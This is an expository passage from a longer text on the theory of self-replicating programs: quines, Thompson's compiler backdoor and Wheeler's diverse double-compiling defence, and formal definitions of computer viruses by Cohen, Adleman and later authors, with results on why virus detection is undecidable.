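A program can also print its own source code by reading it from a file, but it then depends on a storage system that holds the text and returns it on request. If someone deletes the file after the program starts but before it reads the file, the program fails, whereas a quine still prints its text. Gladychev remarks that a real program may simply read its own instructions from a file, and that the recursion theorem guarantees that it doesn't have to.

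An interpreter can also supply a program's own text. Jones describes an experiment in which Amtoft and colleagues computed factorials with Kleene's construction. The running time grew exponentially because the interpreter interpreted itself, one level deeper for each recursive call. The researchers then gave the language a built-in way to run a program and a symbol whose value is the text of the running program, which the interpreter already has. With these additions, the running time grew only in proportion to the input.

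When a user copies a program's file, by contrast, the program doesn't run, and the operating system copies the file as it would a photograph. A program can also have the operating system copy its file. The program then starts the copying, but the operating system supplies the whole procedure.

| Route | Source of the text | Does the program run? | Which edits reach the next copy |
|---|---|---|---|
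| Construction from within | A template inside the program | Yes | Edits to the template |
| Reading its own file | The storage system | Yes | Any edit that leaves it able to read and print |
| A user copies the file | The storage system | No | Any edit |

Zhang and colleagues argue that copying a file is not self-reproduction, because "self" requires a system to make the copy independently of anything else. By that standard nothing reproduces itself, since even a quine needs an interpreter. A quine differs from a program that copies its own file in how much of the copying procedure its text contains. A program that reads its own file is the software counterpart of von Neumann's machine without a tape, which scans its own body.

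### Is a quine a replicator?

Zhang and colleagues call a quine isomorphic to von Neumann's automaton. In their mapping, the string is the description, the step that fills in the template is the constructor, `%r` is the copier, and `print` is the control unit. The comparison works for the double use of the description but fails at the last step, because von Neumann's control unit starts the new machine, while `print` only displays characters. Moschovakis uses the recursion theorem to prove that some Turing machine, started on a blank tape, will write out its own description, though that machine does not build a second one.

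Self-replication requires producing a new system that can also replicate itself, and a quine's output is only text until something runs it. A user can run the output in Python and repeat this for any number of generations, but then the user does the control unit's job. A longer program could start its own offspring by saving its output to a file and having the operating system run the file, though it still wouldn't copy the interpreter.

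Whether a quine is trivial also depends on the interpreter. PHP, a language for web pages, prints any text outside special markers unchanged, so a PHP file that contains only the word `hello` is a quine. It is as trivial as the pattern 1011 in a grid whose rule copies everything. It therefore seems better to apply the word "replicator" to a text together with an environment that runs what the text prints, since a quine on its own is only a description.

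Theorists of computer viruses use the recursion theorem for the self-copying part of a virus and assume an environment full of programs that people will run anyway.

### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates source code into an executable, which a computer can run directly. Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles and use the current version to compile the next. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described how a property can pass from one version of a compiler to the next without appearing in any source code.

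Thompson's first example is harmless. In the language C, the two characters `\n` in a string stand for the character that starts a new line. In his simplified compiler, the rule for translating them amounts to "`\n` becomes `\n`". The rule doesn't give the newline character's number, but it works because the executable that compiles it already contains that number. Suppose a programmer wants `\v` to stand for a vertical tab, character number 11. The existing compiler would reject the rule "`\v` becomes `\v`". So the programmer writes the number 11 once, compiles, installs the new compiler, and then replaces 11 with `\v` in the source. The number no longer appears in the source, yet every later compiler translates `\v` correctly. Thompson wrote that this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

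A deliberate fault can persist in the same way. Thompson's altered compiler has two faults. It mistranslates the program that checks passwords so that one extra password always works, and when it compiles the clean source code of the compiler, it produces a compiler with the same two faults. The second fault requires the technique of a quine because the executable has to reproduce a part of itself that the source lacks. Thompson had noted that a quine can carry any amount of "excess baggage", and the password fault is copied as baggage, like the comment in the Python string. Someone who read all the source code for both programs would find neither fault.

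Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, traces the idea behind Thompson's compiler attack to a 1974 security evaluation by Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who observed that a trap door in a compiler written in its own language could survive recompilation. Wheeler also reports that Thompson successfully tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

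Thompson's compiler reverses the pattern of inheritance in von Neumann's automaton, which passes on changes to its tape but not damage to its body. Thompson's source code corresponds to the tape, and it is clean. The change is in the compiler that translates it. Von Neumann's argument assumed a constructor that builds exactly what the tape describes. If a constructor instead adds something whenever it builds another constructor, all its descendants inherit the addition even though no description contains it.

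Thompson's compiler also goes further than a quine, which only prints its own source code. The compiler's output routinely becomes a working program, because developers compile and install new versions for their own reasons.

### Checking one compiler with another

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people who run code they don't trust. Recompiling everything from source does not help if the compiler itself is compromised. A common test is to have a compiler compile itself and check that the result stays the same, but a compiler with Thompson's backdoor passes because it reproduces itself perfectly. Comparing its output with that of a second, unrelated compiler is also inconclusive, because the two executables would differ almost everywhere, and whether two different programs always behave alike is undecidable in general.

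Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, gets around this by compiling twice. In a simple case, the developers of a suspect compiler X say they produced it by compiling its source code with an earlier build of the same source.

1. Compile X's source code with an unrelated compiler, T. The result, Y, has different instructions from X but should behave in the same way, because the same source code specifies both.
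2. Compile X's source code again, this time with Y, to get Z.
3. Compare Z with X, bit by bit.

If X is faithful to its source, then X and Y must produce the same output from the same input, so Z and X are identical. If X has a hidden fault of Thompson's kind, Z lacks it, so the two files differ. The method therefore replaces an undecidable question about behaviour with a trivial comparison of two files. If the developers used different source code for the earlier compiler, step 1 uses that code instead.

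Wheeler proved formally that if the two files match, the executable corresponds to its source code. The proof assumes that T and the other tools contain nothing that would affect this test, and that T handles the language as the source code requires. A second proof, which also assumes that the compiler gives the same output every time, shows that the files always match when the assumptions hold, so a mismatch means that an assumption has failed. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. For GCC, a large compiler in wide industrial use, he used Intel's compiler at the first stage and got a bit-for-bit identical result after correcting GCC's build process. The comparison also revealed the changes in a small Lisp compiler that someone had deliberately corrupted.

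A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a date stored in the file. A match shows that nothing is hidden from a person who reads the source code, but the source code itself may still be harmful. An attacker could also put the fault into the source code of one version and remove it from the next, so Wheeler recommends repeating the test for every release.

Thompson's moral still holds in a weaker form, because somebody has to trust the compiler T. But T can be slow, limited or even secret, since it only has to compile one program, and different people can repeat the test with different compilers. An attacker would have to corrupt all of them in compatible ways. This seems a good answer to the practical threat, and a better one than readers of Thompson's lecture might expect.

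Other engineers have tried to make it easier to check how an executable was produced. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) credits Thompson's lecture with prompting, years later, the work on reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical executable. The developers of Bitcoin Core adopted the practice in 2011 so that people could check that nobody had altered the program to steal from their wallets. But a reproducible build with a corrupt compiler reproduces the corruption, as *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) points out. Guix, a system for installing software, once started from about 250 megabytes of executables that nobody could realistically audit. Its developers have since worked on a chain that begins with a small interpreter, which runs a simple C compiler, which compiles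 a better one, which compiles an old version of GCC and eventually the current one. This leaves people much less to take on trust, but Thompson had warned that the same kind of fault could also be in the processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

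## Cohen's definition of a computer virus

Unlike a quine, which only prints its text and does not run the result, a computer virus puts copies of itself inside programs that people would run anyway. Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, had this idea in 1983. In *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments*, which he wrote in 1984 and published in a journal in 1987, he defined a virus as a program that can infect others "by modifying them to include a possibly evolved copy of itself". A few people had already written such programs without using the name. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, dates the earliest to about 1980, on Apple II computers.

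Cohen's example virus, V, does four things whenever someone runs a program that contains it:

1. It picks programs at random until it finds one whose first line is not `1234567`, the mark of an infected program.
2. It puts a copy of itself, mark included, at the front of that program.
3. It checks whether some condition holds, such as a date, and does damage if so.
4. It runs the rest of the program that contains it, so the user gets the expected result after a slight delay.

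If Bob runs a program of Alice's that contains a virus, the virus acts with Bob's permissions and can infect his programs too. It doesn't have to break any of the system's rules to do this. A virus also doesn't have to do harm. Cohen described one that asks the user's permission, compresses a program to save disk space, and attaches itself so that it can decompress the program later. He still counted it as a virus because it infects other programs.

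### The experiments

Cohen conceived the first experiment on 3 November 1983, for a weekly seminar on computer security, and his adviser Len Adleman suggested the name "virus". Cohen placed the virus at the start of `vd`, a new program that displayed Unix structures graphically, and announced `vd` on the system's bulletin board. The administrators had agreed to the test. In each of five trials he gained every access right on the system within an hour. The fastest trial took under five minutes, and the average was under 30 minutes. Each infection took less than half a second, so nobody noticed the delay. Even people who knew about the attack ended up with infected programs.

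These trials show that the attack works, but they are weaker evidence of how fast a virus spreads when left alone. All five took place on one system, and Cohen carried out each infection by hand as a precaution. The times probably depended mostly on how soon an administrator tried the new program. Records of sharing on Unix systems, which he collected in August 1984, fit this explanation. Administrators tended to run newly announced programs at once, and a few sociable users accounted for most of the sharing.

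When Cohen announced his results, the administrators banned all further security experiments on the system, including his plan to add traces that could help detect viruses. He had also planned experiments on three other systems, and his prototypes for these had shown in tests that they could find files, infect them and cross from one user to another. After months of negotiation, the administrators refused to allow the experiments, and the security officer would not read the proposals. Cohen attributed both the ban and the refusal to fear.

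| System | Who wrote the virus | Working time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix on a VAX 11/750 | An expert | 8 hours | Five trials, then a ban |
| Tops-20 | An experienced user | 6 hours | No permission to experiment |
| VMS | A novice | 20 hours | No permission to experiment |
| VM/370 | A novice with an experienced helper | 30 hours | No permission to experiment |
| Univac 1108 | A newcomer and a programmer five years out of practice | 26 hours | One demonstration |

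In July 1984, Cohen demonstrated a virus on a Univac system that enforced the Bell-LaPadula model, a secrecy policy under which users cannot read files above their own security level or write to files below it. The virus was crude, with about 250 lines of code and 20 seconds per infection, but it spread from one user to another and from a lower security level to a higher one without exploiting a bug. The model stops secrets from moving to lower levels but lets programs move to higher ones, so a virus written by the least trusted user can reach the most secret files.

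### Three conditions for spread

Cohen traced the spread of viruses to three properties that most useful systems have. First, users share information. Second, sharing is transitive, so if information can pass from Alice to Bob and from Bob to Carol, it can pass from Alice to Carol, whether or not Bob realises it. Third, interpretation is general, so the recipient can run any data they receive as a program. Where all three hold, a virus can reach everyone along a chain of sharing.

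Without sharing, a virus cannot spread beyond the place where it starts, but few people want a computer that doesn't allow sharing. Limiting interpretation also works in special cases. If users can only display files, no file can infect another. However, preventing changes to the interpreter is not enough, because a program written in Basic can infect other Basic programs without altering the Basic interpreter.

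This leaves limits on transitivity, the only option Cohen thought practical. In one scheme, the system labels each file with the number of times its contents have passed between users. A result takes the highest number among its inputs, each further share adds one, and information above some threshold becomes unusable. With a threshold of one, Bob can accept a program from Alice without worrying about the people she trusts. But tracking information flow exactly takes an impractical amount of computation, so a real system must overestimate to be safe. Overestimates lock users out of harmless files, and Cohen argued that such systems therefore drift towards complete isolation.

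A system can also enforce the reverse of the Bell-LaPadula rules, which keeps less trusted programs from moving up. If both sets of rules use the same levels, nothing can move between levels.

### The formal definition

The informal definition leaves "infect" and "evolved copy" to the reader's judgment. Cohen also described a virus more loosely as a sequence of symbols whose interpretation makes other sequences contain viruses (quoted in van Zelst, 2008, *Turing machines and computer viruses*). This description is circular because one must already know what a virus is to recognise the result. Cohen's formal definition avoids the circularity by starting with a set of sequences and testing the set as a whole.

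The definition, which Diomidis Spinellis restates from a 1989 paper by Cohen, concerns a Turing machine M and a set V of finite sequences of tape symbols. The pair (M, V) is a viral set if the following holds for every history of M, every time t, every square j and every sequence v in V:

```
If    M is in its starting state at time t,
      its head is on square j, and
      the tape from square j onwards reads v,

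then  for some v′ in V, some square j′ and some times t″ and t′,
      with t < t″ < t′:
      the tape from square j′ onwards reads v′ at time t′,
      the squares of v′ do not overlap those of v, and
      the head was on one of the squares of v′ at time t″.
```

A virus for M is any member of such a set. (V must have at least one member, or every machine would pass.)

A history is one complete run of M from one initial tape. "Every history" therefore covers everything that could be on the rest of the tape, and v must lead to a new member of V regardless of its surroundings. Because t′ can be arbitrarily late, a virus that lies dormant until a certain date can qualify. But a single tape on which v never leads to a new member of V disqualifies the pair. Cohen's own example V would fail if taken literally, because it would search forever on a disk with no program other than its host.

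The last line of the definition is a proxy for "M wrote v′". Strictly, the head can satisfy it by passing over a v′ that was already there. This makes little difference for any reasonable V, because in some histories the tape starts with no other member of V, so M has to write one.

A small machine shows how this works. Its tape has two symbols, 0 and 1, and it starts in state 1.

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
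|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | stays | stop |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | 2 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 1 | stays | stop |

If this machine starts on a 1, it moves one square to the right, writes a 1 there whatever the square held before, and stops. So {1} is a viral set for it. If the machine starts on a 0, it stops at once, so {0} is not a viral set.

The next machine has the symbols A and B as well as a blank.

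| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | blank | stays | stop |
| 1 | A | A | right | 2 |
| 1 | B | B | right | 3 |
| 2 | anything | B | stays | stop |
| 3 | anything | A | stays | stop |

When the machine starts on A, it writes a B next to it, and when it starts on B, it writes an A. Neither {A} nor {B} is a viral set, because on an otherwise blank tape an A never leads directly to another A, nor a B to another B. But {A, B} is a viral set, because each element produces the other. The two Python programs in the previous section that print each other also meet Cohen's definition together, as long as the output goes onto the same tape, even though neither is a quine. V can also be infinite, so the definition covers the series of programs in which n keeps rising.

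Cohen's definition improves on asking whether a program prints exactly itself. Its drawback is that it doesn't require the members of the viral set V to resemble one another in any way.

### Worms

Both toy machines stop after making one copy. Nothing more happens unless somebody returns the machine to its starting state with its head on the copy. The definition of a viral set assumes such a start each time but does not specify who or what provides it.

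Cohen later defined worms formally, as a subclass of viruses in which the machine also runs the copies. Replacing "stop" in the last row with state 1 turns the first toy machine into a worm. After writing the second 1, the machine is back in its starting state, on the new copy, so it writes a third 1, then a fourth, and so on along the tape.

Most people in computer security don't class worms as viruses. Spafford, for example, says a worm runs independently and travels between machines without changing other programs, whereas a virus needs a host. His examples of worms are the ones John Shoch and Jon Hupp described at Xerox in 1982, which did useful jobs such as delivering mail, and the Internet Worm of November 1988, which clogged thousands of machines. In an earlier paper, Cohen also called it a "common misconception" to class the Xerox worm as a virus, because the worm infects nothing.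 He could later reclassify worms as viruses because his formal definition doesn't mention host programs and covers self-copying in general, of which infection is only one form.

### What counts as a virus depends on the machine

Spinellis lists several theorems from Cohen's 1989 paper. Three of them have short proofs, which the toy machines suggest.

**Every finite sequence is a virus for some machine.** For any sequence v of n symbols, we can build a machine that moves n squares to the right without changing anything, writes v on the next n squares, and stops. The machine needs 2n states besides the stop state. It does the same thing whatever the tape holds, so {v} is a viral set for it.

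For some machines, every sequence is a virus. One example is a machine with one state that always writes a 1 and moves right. If it starts on 0110, it overwrites those four squares with ones and then writes a 1 in the next square. Starting on a 1 also leads to a 1 in the next square. So {0110, 1} is a viral set, and the same argument works for any other sequence.

**For some machines, no sequence is a virus.** A machine that stops immediately never writes anything elsewhere.

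In the first proof, the machine's table contains v, so the v on the tape contributes nothing. The same is true of any pattern on the grid whose rule copies every pattern, and of the PHP file that contains only `hello`. In the second proof, the sequence 0110 counts as a virus even though the machine destroys it and nothing like it appears again. The formal definition doesn't limit how much a "possibly evolved" version can differ from the original, so 0110 can "evolve" into 1 in a single step.

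Cohen's definition includes such machines, however impractical, because it applies to any machine. His test becomes informative once we fix M as something people actually use, such as a processor with an ordinary operating system, and ask which sequences it copies.

### Why no algorithm detects every virus

Cohen's best-known result is that virus detection is undecidable. His argument has the same structure as the proof about quines in the previous section. Suppose a procedure D could examine any program and always tell correctly whether it is a virus. One could then write a program CV that runs D on its own text. If D classifies CV as a virus, CV does nothing; otherwise, it infects another program. Either way D is wrong about CV, so no such D can exist.

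The same argument shows that no procedure can always recognise a virus in its altered forms. Suppose a procedure E could always determine whether two programs behave alike. An evolving virus could then take two forms, P1 and P2, each of which runs E on the pair. If E outputs "alike", P1 prints 1 and P2 prints 0, so they behave differently. If E outputs "different", both print nothing, and because they are otherwise the same, they behave alike.

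Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, instead derives the result from the halting problem. He assumes a perfect detector and uses it to find out whether an arbitrary program P halts:

1. Change P so that whenever it would write to a file, it writes to a temporary copy. P still halts or runs forever as before, but it can no longer infect anything.
2. Add code at the end of P that infects a real file.
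3. Give the combined program to the detector.

The combined program reaches the infecting code only if P halts, so it is a virus exactly when P halts. (Evans's printed formula puts a "not" before the detector's answer, which looks like a slip.) Without Step 1, P might infect a file and then run forever. The detector would then correctly report a virus, and we would wrongly conclude that P halts. Since no algorithm decides whether P halts, no perfect detector exists.

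A similar construction works for viral sets. Given P, we can build a machine that starts on the symbol #, moves right and runs P, clearing each square before using it for the first time. P never uses #. If P halts, the machine writes a # beyond its working area. Then {#} is a viral set for this machine exactly when P halts, so it is also undecidable whether a given pair (M, V) is viral. Here V contains a single known symbol, and the difficulty is all in M. Virus scanning is the opposite case, with a familiar machine and an unknown program, and Evans's argument covers it.

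*Computer Virus Infections*, an article that the US National Security Agency has declassified, gives a shorter argument based on Rice's theorem. The theorem states that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide which programs have it. The article concludes that being infected "would seem" to be such a property. The caution is sensible because the theorem concerns a program's results, not its text, so it applies here only if the files a program changes count among its results.

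### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem rules out an algorithm that is right about every program, but it leaves room for a great deal of useful detection. V is easy to find, for example, because every program it has infected begins with `1234567`. Cohen wrote a replacement for the command that runs programs, and his version refuses any file with that first line. An attacker who knows about it can change the mark to `123456`, and the defender can then look for that. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, the 1984 text of this argument, Cohen concluded that every infection can be caught by some detector, but no detector catches every infection. He expected viruses and defences to evolve against each other, with no clear winner.

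Detectors that make mistakes are also possible under the theorem. One that flags every program misses no viruses, but it would be impractical to use. Real detectors raise a few false alarms and miss a few viruses. As with the halting problem, whether a program is a virus is decidable in principle for real computers, because their memory is finite, but not in practice.

Spinellis considered a much easier task for the detector, recognising the mutated forms of a known virus of bounded length. He proved that doing this reliably is still at least as hard as an NP-complete problem, one of a large class of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. The virus in his proof carries a logical formula, a counter and a flag that is initially false. Each new copy uses the counter to try the next combination of true and false for the formula's variables, adds one to the counter, and permanently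 sets the flag to true if the combination makes the formula true.

For the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", the virus first tries both variables false, which fails, and then x₀ true and x₁ false, which also fails. With x₀ false and x₁ true, the formula is true, so the virus sets its flag to true. After the fourth combination, its counter is full and the flag is still true. A file with this formula, a full counter and a true flag is a genuine descendant of the original virus only if some combination makes the formula true. For a formula with hundreds of variables, nobody knows how to determine this quickly in every case.

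Spinellis also pointed out that a scanner can avoid this problem by reporting any file that has the virus's general form, ignoring the flag and counter. The scan takes time proportional to the length of the file. It will report a few files that could never have descended from the virus, but such files rarely occur. The practical problem is therefore how many false alarms people will tolerate, and he thought that heavily mutating viruses might produce more of them.

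### Are compilers and editors viruses?

Spafford objects that Cohen's formal definition includes every program that can reproduce itself, so compilers, editors and even file-transfer programs would count as viruses. He reports that no formal definition had gained wide acceptance. He prefers John Inglis's definition, in which a virus must reproduce at least partly automatically and must travel by attaching itself to other things, such as programs or disk sectors.

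Cohen accepts part of this, describing a compiler that compiles a new version of itself as a "legitimate virus" because it modifies another program to include an evolved version of itself. He also uses the example to argue that watching a program's behaviour cannot settle whether it is a virus. A compiler makes a new compiler only when it receives certain source code, so an observer would have to recognise that source code in advance, which leads back to the undecidable problem of deciding from a program's text whether it is a virus.

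The complaint is stronger against the informal definition than the formal one. Informally, a virus is a program that *can* infect others, and a compiler can. The formal definition requires a copy in every history, and a compiler that only compiles other programs never makes one. The compiler qualifies only when combined with its own source code and an instruction to compile it. Similarly, a file-transfer program doesn't qualify by itself, because it copies itself only if someone tells it to send its own file. Spafford is still right that the definition doesn't separate viruses from other self-copying software, but this is not a serious defect for someone studying self-copying rather than deciding which programs to delete.

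### Names, users and deception

Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns (1998), in *A Framework for Modelling Trojans and Computer Virus Infection*, object to using the Turing machine as a model. A virus infects other programs, but a Turing machine runs only one, leaving the virus nothing else to infect. Users choose programs by name and expect them to behave in a certain way, and viruses succeed by exploiting those expectations. Some viruses also do harm just by using up time and memory, which cannot matter on a machine with unlimited time and memory.

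Their alternative starts with the complete state of a computer, including a table that links names to programs, and compares a clean state with an infected one. The two must look the same on any check too quick to examine the whole machine, and a certain named program must seem to behave the same in both on most inputs. After most sequences of further commands, however, the two must visibly differ. These conditions describe a Trojan horse, a program that does something unwanted while posing as something else. For it to be a virus, running the clean and infected versions on similar states must also usually produce two states that are related in the same way, though the infected program may have a different name.

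On this account, the question of whether a program is a virus has no answer without a clean program to compare it with. The framework also suggests a defence. If a file system gave every changed file a new version number instead of reusing the old name, infected contents could appear only under new names. This defence works only if the user sees the change, but many systems hide the version numbers and run the latest version by default.

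Thimbleby and colleagues admit that a Turing machine can represent any computable theory of viruses. A universal machine can hold a table of names and a whole disk of programs on its tape. They object that Cohen's definition doesn't mention these things, which seems correct. But their own definition leaves "for most" undefined, as a topic for further research. Because it requires deception, it also excludes Cohen's compression virus, which prompts for permission before it does anything.

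They also criticise the proof about CV, arguing that Cohen merely names a line of his program `infect-executable` and that any other instruction there, such as setting x to 0, would work just as well. They conclude that he proved something about the equality of programs and nothing about viruses in particular. The proof does work for almost any behaviour, but this doesn't weaken it. The proof only requires the existence of code that infects programs, and Cohen had written some. The construction with # also avoids the problem, because it specifies exactly what the machine copies.

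The objection about other programs is harder to dismiss. Thimbleby and colleagues ask whether email scares that people forward to warn their friends are viruses. Cohen's formal definition can include them only if M contains the people who forward them, much as the chain letter needs a reader. Infection was central to Cohen's informal definition, but it has no counterpart in the formal one, where a sequence copies itself onto a tape without any host. Adleman's definition starts instead from the host programs and what a virus does to each of them.

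## Adleman's definition and the definitions built on the recursion theorem

Under Cohen's formal definition, whether a sequence of symbols is a virus depends on the Turing machine that reads it, including how the machine's head moves. Bonfante, Kaczmarek and Marion (2006) explain in *On Abstract Computer Virology from a Recursion-theoretic Perspective* that Adleman wanted a definition that would not depend on any particular model of computation. In *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses* (1988), he therefore described a virus without reference to a tape or head, by what it does to programs and what the altered programs then do.

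This approach works for any programming language that meets three conditions: it can express every computable procedure, it can express an interpreter for itself, and some algorithm S can fix one of a program's inputs in advance, as in the s-m-n theorem. Turing machines meet these conditions, and so would Python on a computer with unlimited memory.

### Injure, infect or imitate

Adleman defines a virus as a function A from programs to programs, rather than as a piece of text. Given the text of a program p, the function returns A(p), the infected form of p. A must be total and computable, which means that some algorithm finishes and outputs A(p) for every p.

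Programs run in an environment, which consists of a fixed number of programs, r, and a fixed number of data files, d. The result of a run, φ_p(r, d), is a possibly altered environment. In every environment, the infected programs must do one of three things. Suppose the host is a text editor that corrects a spelling mistake in a letter, on a computer that also has a calculator:

| Behaviour | What the infected editor does | What the definition requires |
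|---|---|---|
| Injure | Displays a message and ignores the letter | φ_{A(p)}(r, d) = φ_{A(q)}(r, d) for all programs p and q |
| Infect | Corrects the letter and replaces the calculator with its infected form | φ_{A(p)}(r, d) is φ_p(r, d) with A applied to some of the programs |
| Imitate | Corrects the letter and does nothing else | φ_{A(p)}(r, d) = φ_p(r, d) |

"Injure" here means that the result doesn't depend on the host, so displaying a friendly greeting instead of doing the editor's work counts as an injury. Each condition must hold for every host at once, so the environment alone determines which behaviour occurs. For example, if a date stored in one of the data files makes the infected editor injure, it makes the infected calculator injure too.

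Adleman then sorted infected programs by whether there are environments in which they injure and environments in which they infect:

| | Never infects | Sometimes infects |
|---|---|---|
| **Never injures** | Benignant | Carrier |
| **Sometimes injures** | Trojan horse | Virulent |

Cohen's compression virus would produce carriers, if we ignore its request for permission, because the programs it infects still do their own jobs.

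The left-hand column shows that an Adleman virus doesn't have to copy anything, so only the right-hand column matters for a theory of self-copying. The function that leaves every program unchanged, A(p) = p, is a virus because every "infected" program imitates its host. A function that turns every program into the same card game is also a virus, because its outputs injure in every environment. Gladychev notes that such models can cover malicious software in general because they allow for programs that don't replicate.

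Adleman also proved that recognising which programs compute viruses is a Π₂-complete problem, which makes it harder than the halting problem. If a program halts, we can confirm this by running it until it stops. To confirm that a program computes a virus, we would have to check it on infinitely many hosts and environments, and each check might involve a run that never ends. A Π₂ question is whether something eventually happens in every case, and even an imaginary device that always solved the halting problem could not answer all such questions. "Complete" means that every other Π₂ question can be translated into this one. Therefore, no program can list all the programs that compute viruses, and none can list all those that don't.

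### A virus as the solution to an equation

Adleman's definition states conditions on a function without showing that any given kind of virus exists. Bonfante and colleagues wanted a definition from which they could prove existence, so they separated the virus from the rule by which it infects. Their virus, v, is a program. The rule, B, is a computable function that takes v and a host p and returns another program, B(v, p), which they think of as the infected form of p. The program v is a virus for B if, for every p and every input x,

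> φ_v(p, x) = φ_{B(v, p)}(x)

In words, running the virus on a program and an input gives the same result as running the infected form of that program on the input. The virus v is a running program on the left side of the equation and text that B combines with the host program on the right. Von Neumann's automaton uses its tape in the same two ways.

The equation seems circular, because v has to match the behaviour of a program made from v. The recursion theorem removes the difficulty:

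1. Let g(y, p, x) be the result of working out B(y, p) and running it on x. B is computable and the language has an interpreter, so g is computable too.
2. By the recursion theorem, some program v does what g would do with v's own text as its first input: φ_v(p, x) = g(v, p, x). (Here p and x together count as the theorem's second input.)
3. By step 1, g(v, p, x) = φ_{B(v, p)}(x), so v is a virus for B.

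Every computable rule B therefore has at least one virus. One can also choose the behaviour first and derive B from it. For any computable f, there is a virus v such that φ_v(p, x) = f(v, p, x), and B(v, p) is a program for f with v and p fixed as its first two inputs.

For example, a virus that overwrites every program satisfies φ_v(p₁, …, pₙ) = (v, …, v). A program that leaves its neighbour unchanged and adds a copy of itself beside it satisfies φ_v(p) = (v, p). Adleman called programs of the second kind organisms and suggested that computer viruses might be a special case of them. Organisms satisfy the equation but not his own definition, which fixes the number of programs in the environment and so doesn't allow an extra one. This makes the equation more useful for studying self-copying in general, because an organism needs no host.

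In these examples, the virus copies only its own text. Bonfante and colleagues also describe viruses that pass on the rule of infection, with equations such as

> φ_{B(v, p)}(q) = φ_p(B(v, q))

Here, running the infected form of p on a program q gives the same result as running p on the infected form of q. The infected program needs a program for B as well as the text of v, which makes it closer to von Neumann's automaton, whose offspring receive a constructor along with the description. The proof that v and a program for B both exist applies the recursion theorem twice.

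### How much the equation covers

The equation covers all of Adleman's viruses. Given his function A, let B(v, p) = A(p), so that B ignores v. Then a program that computes A(p) and runs the result satisfies the equation.

The converse fails. Bonfante and colleagues describe a "wagger" virus on a computer with two programs. An infected program does its host's job and then swaps the two programs, so a user who asks for one gets the other. The virus doesn't injure in Adleman's sense, because the result still depends on the host. It doesn't imitate, because the programs have changed places, and it doesn't infect, because infection leaves each program in its place, altered or not. The equation is therefore strictly more general than Adleman's definition. But the wagger never copies itself, so the example gives little reason to want the extra generality.

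Cohen's viral sets fit less exactly. Bonfante and colleagues suggest treating v as the Turing machine and its infected forms, B(v, p) for every p, as the viral set. They offer this to show the connection and don't prove an equivalence. Cohen requires each member of the set to produce another member, but the equation doesn't require an infected form to produce further infected forms.

The equation also has solutions that nobody would call viruses. If B(v, p) = p, it becomes φ_v(p, x) = φ_p(x), so every interpreter for the language is a virus for this B. If B(v, p) = S(v, p), where S(v, p) is the text of v with p fixed as its first input, the two sides are equal for every v, so every program is a virus for this B. Similarly, under Cohen's definition, there are Turing machines on which every sequence is a virus.

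Bonfante and colleagues concede that their definition includes many programs that could hardly be called viruses. They defend it as a general principle for proving that viruses of a given kind exist. Marion, one of the three, later went further in *From Turing machines to computer viruses* (2012), which presents Kleene's theorem as essential to understanding self-replication. The theorem explains how a program in any language that meets the three conditions can use its own text, but the choice of B or f determines whether the program then copies that text.

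### Viruses that change form

A polymorphic virus changes its text when it copies itself, usually so that scanners can't find a fixed pattern. Bonfante and colleagues represent such a virus using the fact that any equation of this kind has infinitely many solutions. Adding a comment to a Python program, for instance, changes its text but not its behaviour, so a virus with an added comment still satisfies the equation. An algorithm can easily list infinitely many solutions, though no algorithm can list them all.

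They define a virus generator, Gen, as a computable function that gives a different virus, Gen(i), for each number i. For any computable f, there is a generator such that

> φ_{Gen(i)}(p, x) = f(r, i, p, x), where r is a program for Gen

So each form can use its own number and the program that generates all the forms. If f runs r on i + 1, then φ_{Gen(i)}(p, x) = Gen(i + 1), and each form produces the next. The Python program in which n rises by one at each copy behaves this way, with n as the form's number.

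A viral set in Cohen's sense can be any collection whose members produce one another. The forms of a generated virus must all come from one algorithm, but they need not resemble each other, because f can do something quite different for each i.

Bonfante and colleagues credit the first formal definition of the mutation process to Zuo and Zhou, who in 2004 extended Adleman's scheme by numbering each infected program. When a program numbered i infects another, the new infected program is numbered i + 1. A single host therefore has infinitely many infected forms, and the generator theorem covers them all. Later, *A Classification of Viruses through Recursion Theorems* derived four classes of virus, two of them polymorphic, from Kleene's theorem and a related result by the logician Raymond Smullyan. Beaucamps (2008) took the same approach to mutation further in *Extended recursion-based formalization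 of virus mutation*.

### Is B(v, p) really the infected program?

Gladychev argues that it isn't. The equation requires that running the virus give the same result as running the infected host. But suppose a virus attaches its code to the end of other programs, and its host deletes every other file on the computer. The infected host deletes the files before the virus code runs, so the virus has nothing left to infect. When the virus runs by itself, it infects every program. The results differ, although the infected host is an ordinary case of infection.

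One could answer that v receives p as a separate input and may run it first, which makes the two sides agree again. But then v has to do the host's job as well as its own, so it is no longer just the code that travels from program to program. The theorem survives Gladychev's objection, but its symbols don't mean quite what Bonfante and colleagues took them to mean.

His alternative separately specifies what the virus does to the system, what the infected form of a program is, and what that form does when it runs. This lets him define some familiar kinds of virus that earlier theories did not cover.

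- A document virus infects files that some other program interprets, such as a word processor. Opening the infected document must give the same result as running the virus on the system and then opening the original document.
- A source code virus must meet a similar condition after compilation. Compiling and running the infected source is equivalent to running the virus and then the program compiled from the clean source.
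- A companion virus leaves its host unmodified in one file and takes its place in another. Bonfante and colleagues had given an equation for companion viruses, but a single file with both the virus and the host in it would satisfy their equation too. Gladychev requires the infected form to contain only an identifier for the host, such as a file path, which is useless without the rest of the system.

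The first two definitions name the interpreter or compiler and require it to be present on the computer, so a document can be infectious on one computer but not on another. His definitions don't cover users' choices or antivirus software, and he leaves a fuller model of the operating system to later work.

### Sharper limits on detection

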